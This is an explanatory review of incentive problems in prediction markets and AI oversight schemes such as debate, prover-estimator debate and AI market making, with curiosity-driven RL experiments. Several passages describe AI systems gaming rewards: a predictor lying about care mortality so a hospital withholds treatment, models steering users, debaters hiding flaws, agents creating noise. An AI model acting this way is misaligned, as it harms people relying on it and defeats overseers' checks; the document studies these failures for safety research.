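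In the election market, Alice's and Bob's information is complementary. Knowing Alice's vote would make Bob's more useful for predicting the result, so revealing it would raise his profit at her expense. He earns least if she doesn't move the price. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading isn't an equilibrium in such markets if at least one person trades more than once and everyone's information always makes some difference to the right price.

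If the election market has no last round, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades. Suppose one did, with Alice and Bob making the last two trades honestly. Bob would then trust Alice's price, so she could profit by bluffing and then correcting the price after he trades. Since she would gain by changing her strategy, this could not be an equilibrium. The information may still come out gradually, but after no trade can everyone be sure that the price reflects all of it.

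Many real questions match neither example. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) shows that honest trading is an equilibrium in some of these mixed cases, but it has no general rule for identifying them.

### A bluff with two coins

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. In a market with b = $100, they bet on whether both coins landed heads. The market opens at the correct probability of 25%. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Her honest probability is 50% if her coin landed heads and zero if it landed tails.

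*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, an earlier version of the same research by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, points out why Bob can't simply trust Alice. If he did, Alice could post 50% when she had tails, as if she had heads. Bob would post 100% if he had heads. Alice would then post zero and collect an infinite payout, because the logarithmic score for an outcome with a posted probability of zero is minus infinity.

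They next assume that Alice can make her opening trade in only two ways, honestly or as if she has heads. With fair coins, their equilibrium formula implies that Alice bluffs one time in three when she has tails. If Bob has heads and sees her post 50%, he allows for a possible bluff and posts 75% instead of 100%. Bluffing costs Alice $41 immediately. Half the time Bob has heads, and she makes $139 by correcting his 75% to zero. Her expected profit is $29, the same as if she had posted zero at the start, so she has no reason to bluff more or less often.

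Alice can do even better by leaving the price at 25% until Bob has traded, if Bob infers nothing from her waiting. The table compares her options, with results averaged over both coins. The last column is b times the average relative entropy from the posted price to the price that would reflect both coins.

| Alice's opening trade | Alice's expected profit | Bob's expected profit | Error left in the price after Bob trades |
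|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest, and Bob knows it | $21.58 | $34.66 | $0 |
| Sometimes bluffs when she has tails | $28.77 | $27.47 | $18.74 |
| Waits | $34.66 | $21.58 | $34.66 |

In each case Alice's final trade corrects the price, so the damage is temporary. But anyone who relied on the market before then would have had a worse forecast, and the more profitable Alice's strategy, the worse the forecast.

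Gao and colleagues prove that waiting is the general pattern in finite markets of the election type, again assuming that everyone's information always matters. If Alice's last turn comes after Bob's, in every equilibrium she reveals nothing until he has finished. Gao and colleagues describe the traders as racing to delay. This is probably the worst outcome for a sponsor who wants information early.

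Other market designs can also reward delay. In a dynamic parimutuel market, people who backed the right outcome share all the money wagered, so later buyers dilute the earlier ones' winnings. Chen and colleagues consider a trader in such a market who believes an event has probability p, sees a price of 50%, and expects the next trader to know the outcome. The trader's best move is to raise the price only to p². Someone who is 80% sure would therefore raise it to 64%, and someone less than about 71% sure wouldn't trade at all.

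### What it costs to discourage bluffing

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to shrink gains and losses by a constant factor δ, less than 1, with each successive trade. If δ is 0.9, the gain or loss on the twentieth trade is 14% of its normal size.

They explain why this works using the error left in the price, as in the table's last column. Without discounting, a trade's expected profit equals the amount by which it reduces this error. Each trader can guarantee a minimum profit by trading honestly at the first opportunity, so every equilibrium must give them at least that much. When later profits are discounted, the traders can reach these minimums only by earning much of the money early, which requires reducing the error early. For two alternating traders with unconditionally independent information, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected error falls at least exponentially in every equilibrium.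 The decline is faster for smaller δ and slower when the traders' information is more complementary.

Traders may still bluff under this rule, but they can't keep the price wrong indefinitely. However, discounting reduces the reward for a trader who has only just learned something as much as for one who held it back. In the two-coin market, the sponsor would have to cut the value of Alice's last trade by about 38% to make waiting less profitable than always being honest. The same cut would apply to someone who arrived late with new information.

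A sponsor can instead pay more to make traders honest. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) identify three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for honesty in ordinary market scoring rules, and consider them hard to satisfy in practice. They design markets in which traders are honest without any of these conditions. These markets have a higher worst-case loss for the sponsor, and they show that the increase is the smallest that can achieve this.

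*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes three payment schemes that keep forecasters honest even when they think ahead. One of them also gets forecasters to report promptly in almost all the settings the paper considers. Ban notes that there had been no simple test for which prediction settings are safe under the usual rules, and provides one that covers many questions with continuous outcomes.

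### Traders who control the outcome

Honest reporting is not enough if traders can change the event, because a saboteur can bet on failure, cause it, and still have reported an accurate probability.

*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) studies a market on a vote in which the traders also take part. Alice and Bob each have a private opinion, 0 or 1. Alice trades, then Bob may or may not trade, and then both vote. The market pays according to the average vote. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes for his real opinion, but anyone who has traded votes for whatever makes them the most money.

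When Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice effectively collude without speaking to each other. Suppose the market uses the logarithmic rule, opens at 50%, and has b = $100. Alice moves the price to 20%, and Bob can infer that she will vote 0, because that is now the profitable vote for her. Bob could also vote 0 and move the price to zero, or he could vote 1 and move the price to 50%. Either choice would earn him $22. If Alice had moved the price any lower, Bob would have earned more by voting against her, so stopping at 20% earns her as much as possible while keeping him willing to vote 0.

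Bob goes along in equilibrium, and Alice earns $47. Together they earn $69, the most the sponsor can lose. The market's final price predicts the vote exactly, but Bob's vote no longer depends on his opinion, and Alice's may not match hers. If the sponsor was paying to learn their opinions, the market has destroyed that information.

When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to guess his honest vote, and her price equals her real expectation of the average vote. If their opinions are related, an observer can work out her opinion from the price, even if her vote doesn't match it. Under the logarithmic rule, collusion gives way to informative prices only if Bob stays out of the market at least 80% of the time. In two examples that Chakraborty and Das plot, the switch comes at 83% and 96%.

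A sponsor could therefore reduce collusion by keeping most decision-makers out of the market. This would also exclude some of the best-informed people, because the power to affect an outcome sometimes gives a trader an advantage in predicting it, as Chakraborty and Das point out. Adding voters who don't trade helps a little in their model. With enough uncertainty about the other votes, Bob's trade starts to reveal his own opinion even when Alice's trade is uninformative.

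Another approach gives everyone a stake in the outcome the sponsor wants. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it never rewards actions that harm the sponsor, though it may reward helpful ones. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives working to speed up a software release as an example of a helpful action.

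A simple bonus can align a forecaster's incentives with an employer's. Suppose a company pays an employee 1 point minus their Brier score for forecasting whether its product will launch. An employee who thinks the chance is 50% and reports it expects 0.75 points. By sabotaging the launch and forecasting 0%, the employee gets 1 point. If the company adds a bonus of 1 point for a launch, the employee expects 1.25 points without sabotage and still gets 1 with it. In general, an employee who truthfully forecasts a launch probability of q expects 1 + q² points, so making a launch less likely lowers their expected payment. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so employees still maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they believe.

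The bonuses can be expensive, because if any of a hundred employees could sabotage the product, all hundred need one. In an ordinary market scoring rule, by contrast, the sponsor's maximum loss doesn't depend on how many people trade. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned scheme with n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as one that ignores sabotage. The sponsor also has to know in advance which outcomes are undesirable, although Shi and colleagues extend their results to sponsors who are uncertain about this.

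### Predictors who advise on a decision

A predictor with no other power over events can still influence them if someone acts on its predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital deciding whether to give certain patients extra care, where 90% of them will die without it and 20% will die with it. The hospital asks an AI system to predict mortality under each option, chooses the option with the lower predicted mortality, and scores the prediction for that option once the outcome is known.

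An honest system would lead the hospital to provide the care. Its expected logarithmic penalty would then be the entropy of a 20% risk, or 0.50 nats. If the system instead falsely claims that mortality with care would exceed 90%, the hospital will withhold the care, and the system's honest prediction of 90% mortality without care will have an expected penalty of only 0.33 nats. Because the hospital withholds the care, it never tests the false claim.

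Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a single predictor advises someone who always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make honesty optimal in every case. They also found that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse choice. The research agenda *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites this finding in describing market-based decision-making as a generally hard problem.

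Hudson reviews two earlier ways around the impossibility. The decision-maker can give every option some chance of being chosen at random, so that any prediction might be tested, but the hospital would then sometimes have to withhold care it knew would save lives. Alternatively, the decision-maker can let the expert choose the option and pay the expert in proportion to how good the result is, which requires assigning a numerical value to every possible result.

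Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and give each one its raw score minus the average raw score of the others. These adjusted scores always add up to zero. If both predictors know the true figures, steering the hospital towards a more predictable option improves both raw scores equally, so neither predictor gains. The hospital also judges each option by the most favourable prediction anyone makes about it. If one predictor exaggerates the danger of extra care, the other can report 20%, get the care chosen, and score higher because its prediction is more accurate.

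Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the best option and receives an honest prediction about it, and that no other type of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this for every decision-maker. Predictions about the rejected options may be wrong, because the predictors have no reason to lie about them but don't always have a reason to be accurate. The decision-maker can get honest predictions for more options by sometimes choosing at random among the acceptable ones.

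Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose whichever action the predictions made look best. Hudson trained some models on ordinary prediction accuracy and let them learn from how their predictions affected the user's choice. These models became very accurate about the actions the user chose, partly by steering the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. For models trained with zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions improved and the user's benefit kept rising.

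In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Training them with zero-sum scoring between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed more of the manipulation, and did so faster, than just eliminating the reward for manipulating. This is encouraging, but Hudson designed the simulation to make manipulation easy to learn and hasn't tried the method on real data.

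Hudson's score and the market scoring rule both subtract someone else's score, but Hudson's removes the incentive to manipulate and the market scoring rule creates it. Hudson's score compares the forecaster with an equally informed rival, who predicts the result of any manipulation just as well, so the manipulator gains nothing. The market scoring rule compares the trader with an earlier price, which doesn't reflect a plan the trader made after it was posted, so the trader can profit by carrying out that plan.

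This also shows how Hudson's method could fail if one predictor could secretly sabotage the hospital's equipment. Its rival, unaware of the plan, would give the resulting deaths a low probability. The saboteur's expected advantage would be the relative entropy from the rival's prediction to the truth, which is also the formula for the trader's profit, so the saboteur would gain most from the outcome its rival least expected. Hudson's proofs assume that all predictors have the same information, and Hudson suggests relaxing this assumption in future work. Predictors that disagreed slightly remained honest in the simulation, but small random disagreements are a much easier test than a secret plan.

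### Prizes for rank

Many forecasting tournaments give prizes only to the top-ranked contestants. This undermines even a proper scoring rule, because a contestant wants the best chance of finishing first rather than the best expected score. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that forecasters who care about their rank report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

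Suppose ten contestants forecast a single event, and all think it has a 70% chance of happening. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one reports 80% while the rest report 70%, that contestant wins outright when the event happens, so their chance of the prize rises to 70%. The exaggeration makes the forecasts worse but does not affect the event. A contestant who could influence the event, however, would have the same motive as the trader, since the surest way to finish first is to be the only one who expected what happened.

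Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues propose a remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). For each question, the organisers hold a lottery for a single point, and whoever collects the most points wins the prize. With n contestants and scores between 0 and 1, each contestant's chance of getting the point is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

This chance rises in direct proportion to the contestant's own score, so an honest forecast gives the best chance of winning each point. If contestants consider the questions independent, honesty also gives them the best chance of winning the prize. However, the most accurate forecaster is not certain to win, and the organisers need a large number of questions before skill reliably outweighs luck.

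## Formal results on debate and AI market making

A forecaster's score depends on how an event turns out. Many questions people want to ask AI systems, such as whether a plan is safe, have no such event, so the systems can only be scored on what a judge comes to believe. Debate and AI market making both do this. Debate rewards a system based on the judge's final belief, while market making also rewards how far a prediction of that belief moves. This difference determines whether a system can gain by confusing people.

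### What wins a debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two agents. Each states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each agent picks its strongest objection.

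Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The same judge checking a single agent's work can settle only questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Whether human judges do as well depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question.

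In debate, each agent maximizes its probability of winning, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The payoff depends only on the verdict, not on information gain, so a debater who lowers the judge's credence from 50% to 10% and then raises it to 90% does no better than one who raises it straight to 90%.

Debaters may still want to confuse the judge. If the judge is 90% sure that Alice is right, Bob improves his chances by making the judge less certain. Bringing the judge down to 50% raises the judge's entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Bob would do better still by making the judge sure that Bob is right. He creates uncertainty because he is losing, and he gets no reward for removing it.

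In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano changed the payoff after testing debate with people. Paying for wins rewards overconfidence, as rank-based prizes do in forecasting tournaments. If an honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely and a dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest one looks better 98% of the time. They instead paid each debater its own score minus its opponent's, under a proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, the honest debater in this example scores 0.12 bits higher on average. The expected payoff is again relative entropy, but like Hudson's zero-sum score, it compares two forecasts of the same claim, so neither debater can gain from a worse forecast it caused earlier.

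### Paying to change someone's mind

The problem arises when a designer pays an agent for changing someone's beliefs. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace suggests hiring an untrustworthy expert and paying them each time their evidence changes your mind within a set period. The expert can choose which evidence to show but can't fake it. Grace argues that the most profitable strategy must leave you with the correct conclusion, because otherwise the expert could earn one more payment by showing you the rest of the evidence.

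That may be true of your final belief, but the scheme also pays for every change along the way. If the expert has five pieces of evidence for a claim and four against, each strong enough to move you between 50% and 90%, showing you all nine together changes your belief once, from 50% to 90%, while alternating them changes it nine times and still leaves you at 90%. You pay nine times as much, and your belief is wrong for part of the period.

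Paying the expert by the distance your belief moves would reward hinting before answering, as it did for the adviser with a single hint. Paul Christiano raised this objection to Grace's scheme. The expert can earn much more by splitting the information into many weak hints. If each hint moves your belief up or down by one percentage point, going from 50% to certainty takes 2,500 hints on average, and the distances add up to 25, against 0.5 for giving the answer immediately. If the hints are a tenth as strong, the average total is 250.

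Squaring each distance removes this advantage. The squares add up to 0.25 on average in all three cases.

### How much a belief should move

That agreement is an instance of a general result. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, consider someone whose probability for a yes-or-no question is π₀ at first, then π₁, π₂ and so on. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes, and measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. If the person updates correctly, then on average

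movement = fall in π(1 − π).

The proof takes two lines. For a single step from π to π′, some algebra gives

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

On average, a correct reasoner's next belief equals their current belief, so π − π′ averages zero, and therefore so does the right-hand side. This holds for any evidence, however many pieces it comes in.

Suppose a judge goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again. Each step adds 0.4² = 0.16, so movement is 0.48. Uncertainty falls by only 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09, so movement is three times the fall in uncertainty. By the single-step formula, the whole excess of 0.32 comes from the step from 0.9 back to 0.5.

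This path alone doesn't prove that the judge is reasoning incorrectly, because evidence sometimes does reverse, and a perfect reasoner could follow exactly this path with a probability of up to 6%. A much longer series of swings would be stronger evidence of a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a correct reasoner who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. A judge swinging between 50% and 90% would exceed that on the thirteenth swing.

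An excess that persists on average over many questions does show that the judge's beliefs are too extreme, because they tend to drift back towards 50%. An adviser who notices this and earns a fee for squared movement can collect more, on average, than the judge's starting uncertainty. No strategy can do that against a judge who updates correctly and accounts for the adviser's habits. For example, a client who knew that Grace's expert always alternated the evidence wouldn't go to 90%.

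Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over three thousand forecasters and found that the predictions moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Overreacting to ordinary news has the same effect as being manipulated, so the excess doesn't show that anyone was manipulating them.

The test can also miss planted errors. At π = 0.5 the factor 2π − 1 is zero, so a step away from 50% never registers as excess, however unjustified it is. An adviser could mislead a neutral judge every time, and the test would detect nothing until the judge started to recover.

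### Arguments with a hidden flaw

A debater can also win by making a question too complicated to resolve. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The debates were recursive. A debater broke an argument into smaller claims, and the debate moved to one of those claims, repeating until it reached something the judge could assess. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

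Their example from formal logic shows how to construct one. A debater defending a false claim F chooses an unrelated statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the implication is false because F is false. If A is false, the implication is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The debater can then split both assertions in the same way, which makes four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw.

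The honest debater knows that F is false but can only say that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano saw no general way for a judge to tell the two cases apart without checking a large share of the steps. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes.

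This case fails the first condition of the test for manufactured uncertainty, because the debater earns its reward by winning, not by removing uncertainty. The debater does affect the uncertainty, though. Each round of splitting adds one bit of uncertainty about where the flaw is, so ten rounds add ten bits, and the judge can end up less sure than before. As with the tossed coin, nobody needed to know the answer until the debater created the question. The case would pass the test if the designer rewarded the debater for every small claim it settled, because the debater could then keep splitting claims to create more of them.

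### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. One agent, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

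Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a person then checks it, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. Under the earlier rules, an honest opponent guessing at random would have lost this debate nine times in ten.

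The full protocol repeats this over several levels, with human judgement only at the last one. The prover earns a reward for spotting inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities at one level and the next, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise from level to level, so an honest prover who loses at first to a lying estimator can more than recover its losses later.

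The guarantees assume that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of error, there is at most a 4% chance that this claim is wrong. An argument in which ten steps must all hold has ρ = 10.

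If both assumptions hold, an honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of recursion, against any estimator. The other half of the theorem needs neither assumption. Against every prover there is an estimator, with computing needs not too far above the prover's, that limits the prover's average payoff to

P(prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

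where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that obfuscates therefore gains almost nothing by it.

The guaranteed payoff can be much smaller for a fragile argument. With three levels, it is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but only 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The margin η is useful only if it is smaller than the payoff, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², so the bound for ρ = 10 is about 1,500 times as large. The bound also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per level. For ten subclaims, that factor alone exceeds a billion, so the method is only practical for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

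The protocol doesn't distinguish fragile true arguments from obfuscated false ones. It rejects both, so some correct answers will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

A prover that gains from the estimator's mistakes has the same motive as a bluffing trader, who wants others to be wrong before the next trade. The difference is that the estimator is penalized for every mistake, so training pushes it to stop making them. In the theorem, however, the estimator adapts to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. A prover that learned faster than the estimator during training could presumably still gain by misleading it.

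### Predicting where the judge will end up

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) turns Grace's idea into a way of training AI. A model called M predicts how a person will answer a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, then writes something to shift that prediction as far as possible. The two models repeat these steps until M's predictions stop changing. The person then reads everything the adversary wrote and answers the question. Training rewards M for predicting this answer and the adversary for the shifts it caused. After training, the designer discards the adversary and uses M to answer questions.

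AI market making takes its name from a prediction market in which a trader can change the event being predicted. Such a trader profits by moving the true probability away from the price, so a stable price suggests that no profitable manipulation remains. Hubinger applies this to a market on what a person will believe. The trader changes the person's belief with arguments, and the scheme deliberately rewards this, though a market sponsor would call it outcome manipulation. Hubinger hopes that the stable price is what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument.

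If M merely reported the judge's current belief, an adversary would gain by introducing an error and then correcting it. A misleading argument that moved the belief from 50% to 10%, followed by a correction that moved it to 90%, would earn 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, while going straight to 90% would earn only 0.4.

But M is trained to predict the judge's *final* belief. Once M learns that the correction always follows, it predicts 90% from the start and keeps that prediction after the misleading argument, so neither argument earns a reward. Hubinger makes this point in reply to a commenter, saying that a fully trained adversary has no reason to attempt a deception that another argument will undo.

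This protection covers only what M can predict. Augenblick and Rabin extend their result from beliefs to estimates of any quantity. On average, the squared movement of a correct predictor's estimates equals the fall in the variance of the quantity. If the judge's final answer is certain in advance, the adversary earns nothing, so it has a reason to make that answer uncertain.

### The adversary that keeps quiet

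One commenter on Hubinger's proposal found a way to do this. Suppose the question is how many of a huge number of coins landed heads. M and the adversary can see every coin, but the judge sees only those the adversary reveals and counts each hidden coin as half a head. Each coin the adversary reveals at random shifts the judge's answer by half a head and M's prediction by nearly as much, so the adversary earns about 0.5 every round. If M could report the true total from the start and the judge always ended up agreeing, the adversary would earn nothing.

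The incentive is easier to see with one coin and one round. The coin shows heads, and the judge will put the probability of heads at 100% if the adversary reveals the coin and 50% otherwise.

- If the adversary always reveals the coin, M predicts 100%. The adversary earns nothing by revealing it, but would earn 0.5 by keeping quiet.
- If the adversary never reveals it, M predicts 50%, and revealing it would earn 0.5.
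- If the adversary reveals it half the time, M predicts 75%, and either choice earns 0.25.

Only the last arrangement is stable. In it, the adversary chooses at random whether to show the judge the first coin, and half the time the judge learns nothing.

Hubinger responds that both models should be *myopic*, meaning that each optimises only its reward for the current step. This addresses Christiano's objection to Grace, since a myopic adversary wouldn't split information into small pieces to earn more later. Hubinger also excludes any adversary that considers how its general strategy affected M's earlier training. Even this strict version fails in the one-coin case, because an adversary that treats M's prediction as fixed still earns 0.5 by keeping quiet whenever M predicts that it will reveal the coin. Longer runs might work better, because a coin hidden in one round can still be revealed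 in the next.

The same commenter suspected that the procedure might never settle, because whenever M approximates the final answer well, the adversary has a reason to switch arguments. If for every answer, even a true one, there is some argument that would persuade the judge to abandon it, then only a random mixture of strategies can be stable.

Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that an unchanging belief may not be correct. The adversary's first message could persuade the judge of something false and also persuade them to read no further, so their belief would stay the same. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same weakness.

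A third worry is when to stop presenting arguments. If someone in 1690 had asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea, no feasible number of arguments would have settled a reader's view. After a fixed number of rounds, the answer would have depended mostly on the reader's background. Hubinger intends to stop only when M's predictions converge, but can't say what M would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

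The commenters also compared how much each method can check. Suppose the judge can verify only the sum of two numbers. To add N numbers, debate needs a number of steps proportional to log N, because the judge follows only the disputed branch. Market making seems to need about N steps, since the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's subtotals. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite M's own predictions for the subtotals, which would make the argument very short. But this could allow circular reasoning, since M's wrong answer that 8 − 5 = 2 could rest on its wrong answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. A designer can prevent this in simple arithmetic by requiring each claim to rest on smaller ones, but for most questions it isn't clear what "smaller" would mean.

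Hubinger concedes that some bad arguments may be more convincing than any good one, even after the judge has heard every reply. Experiments don't yet address manipulative adversaries. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tried market making on language models but assumed that both models took part in good faith.

### Paying in hindsight

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) starts with a simpler way to mislead a judge, which is to leave out context. An event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows a striking fact that would raise a buyer's estimate to 40%, and a qualification that would bring it down to 20%. If the buyer immediately pays for the improvement they perceive, measured by relative entropy, the seller should reveal only the fact, because it earns 0.45 bits alone and 0.06 bits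 with the qualification. The buyer overpays despite inspecting the information first, because they haven't seen the qualification that shows what the fact is worth.

Their remedy for markets is *recursive inspection*. The buyer delegates the purchase to a language model, which can read the offers before deciding. The model can also buy information about whether the offers are worth buying, through another delegate, and so on to a fixed depth. Each decision draws on everything bought at deeper levels. This matters because advice about a purchase can also bear on the original problem. In their example, a buyer choosing a meal learns that raw legumes are toxic, and a deeper purchase reveals that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used the second fact only to judge the first and then forgot it, they would eat rice instead of boiled legumes, the better meal.

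Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no other protocol gives the buyer a higher expected benefit, calculated before the offers are known, as long as decisions may not use information that was offered for them but not bought. The proof assumes that the buyer reasons perfectly and knows how likely each offer is.

A second mechanism, proposed for training AI, generalizes market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of a model add information one after another until none expects to gain by adding more. At each stage, the judge records the decision they would make. After seeing all the information, the judge works out how much each contribution improved the decision and rewards the copies accordingly.

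In the example above, suppose one copy supplies the striking fact, moving the judge from 10% to 40%, and another supplies the qualification, moving the judge to 20%. Measured against the final 20%, the first copy made the forecast worse and loses 0.07 bits, while the second earns 0.13 bits for the correction. Together they earn 0.06 bits, the same as a single copy that gave both pieces at once. Intermediate forecasts cancel out of the total, so planting an error and then correcting it doesn't increase the total reward, and the copy that planted the error loses.

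The judge's final view still has to be right. If both copies withheld the qualification, the judge would stay at 40% and award 0.45 bits. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore allow as many contributors as needed, since a newcomer could always earn 0.13 bits by revealing the qualification. They prove that in equilibrium the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the others add nothing.

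That may not be the best thing to say. Suppose a true claim has a mistaken rebuttal that is easy to make, but answering it takes far more work than the right decision is worth. The first copy won't make the claim, because a later copy would rebut it and defending it wouldn't be worth the effort. This differs from obfuscation, which protects a false claim by making its flaw too hard to find. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the judge's loss can be bounded by the effort needed to defend the right answer, but they haven't yet proved it.

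## Experiments with curious agents

The results on debate and markets describe players who find the best available strategy. A program that learns by trial and error might never discover that it can profit from creating uncertainty, so experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice. Researchers have run most of these experiments in mazes and video games. In some, the agent finds a source of noise and wastes time on it, while in others it makes the noise itself, which is closer to tossing a coin just to see how it lands.

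### From error to improvement

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and a worse prediction earns a larger reward. Predictions are usually worst in places the agent hasn't visited, so the agent is rewarded for going somewhere new, and the reward fades as the model learns.

The reward doesn't fade if the errors come from randomness. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) recounts that this problem emerged quickly, and that Schmidhuber responded in the same year by rewarding learning progress, measured as the fall in error, rather than the error itself.

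*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". Schmidhuber later expressed the idea in terms of compression. An agent that has found a pattern in its history can store that history in fewer bits, and its reward is the rate at which the stored history shrinks. Static has no pattern, so the agent gets no reward for observing it.

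Rewards for error became popular again in 2017, when Deepak Pathak and colleagues found a way to filter out some of the noise. They trained a network to predict, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. They then rewarded the agent only for errors in predicting features that helped with this task. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help identify the agent's action, so the agent gets no reward for watching them. But the filter doesn't exclude noise that the agent causes, because a sudden change on the screen is a good clue that the agent has just pressed a button.

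### A television with a remote control

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave agents only an error-based reward in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. With Pathak's features, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, each run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so an agent that made the screen more complicated also played well.

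Burda and colleagues saw no sign in these games that agents were exploiting randomness, so they built a maze to provoke it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned one point for reaching the goal. An agent with no curiosity reward never found the goal. An agent with the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

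They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, both with Pathak's features and with features from an untrained random network. In long enough runs, the agents still sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

The agent created this noise, since the channel changed only when it pressed the button. If each press is equally likely to show any of 30 pictures, an agent that has learned everything about the television still has 4.9 bits of uncertainty about the next picture. Burda and colleagues point out that, with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent will seek out whatever has the most entropy. Once the agent has finished learning, rewarding it for surprise is the same as rewarding it for removing uncertainty, and it can create more uncertainty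 by pressing the button.

### Firing at walls

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) found that an agent created its own surprises in a standard environment. Their agents had two minutes to reach a goal in a randomly generated maze as many times as possible, earning ten points each time. The simulator, DMLab, gives agents a laser-like gadget by default, although it was useless for this task. An agent with Pathak's reward learned to fire the gadget until it ran out of ammunition.

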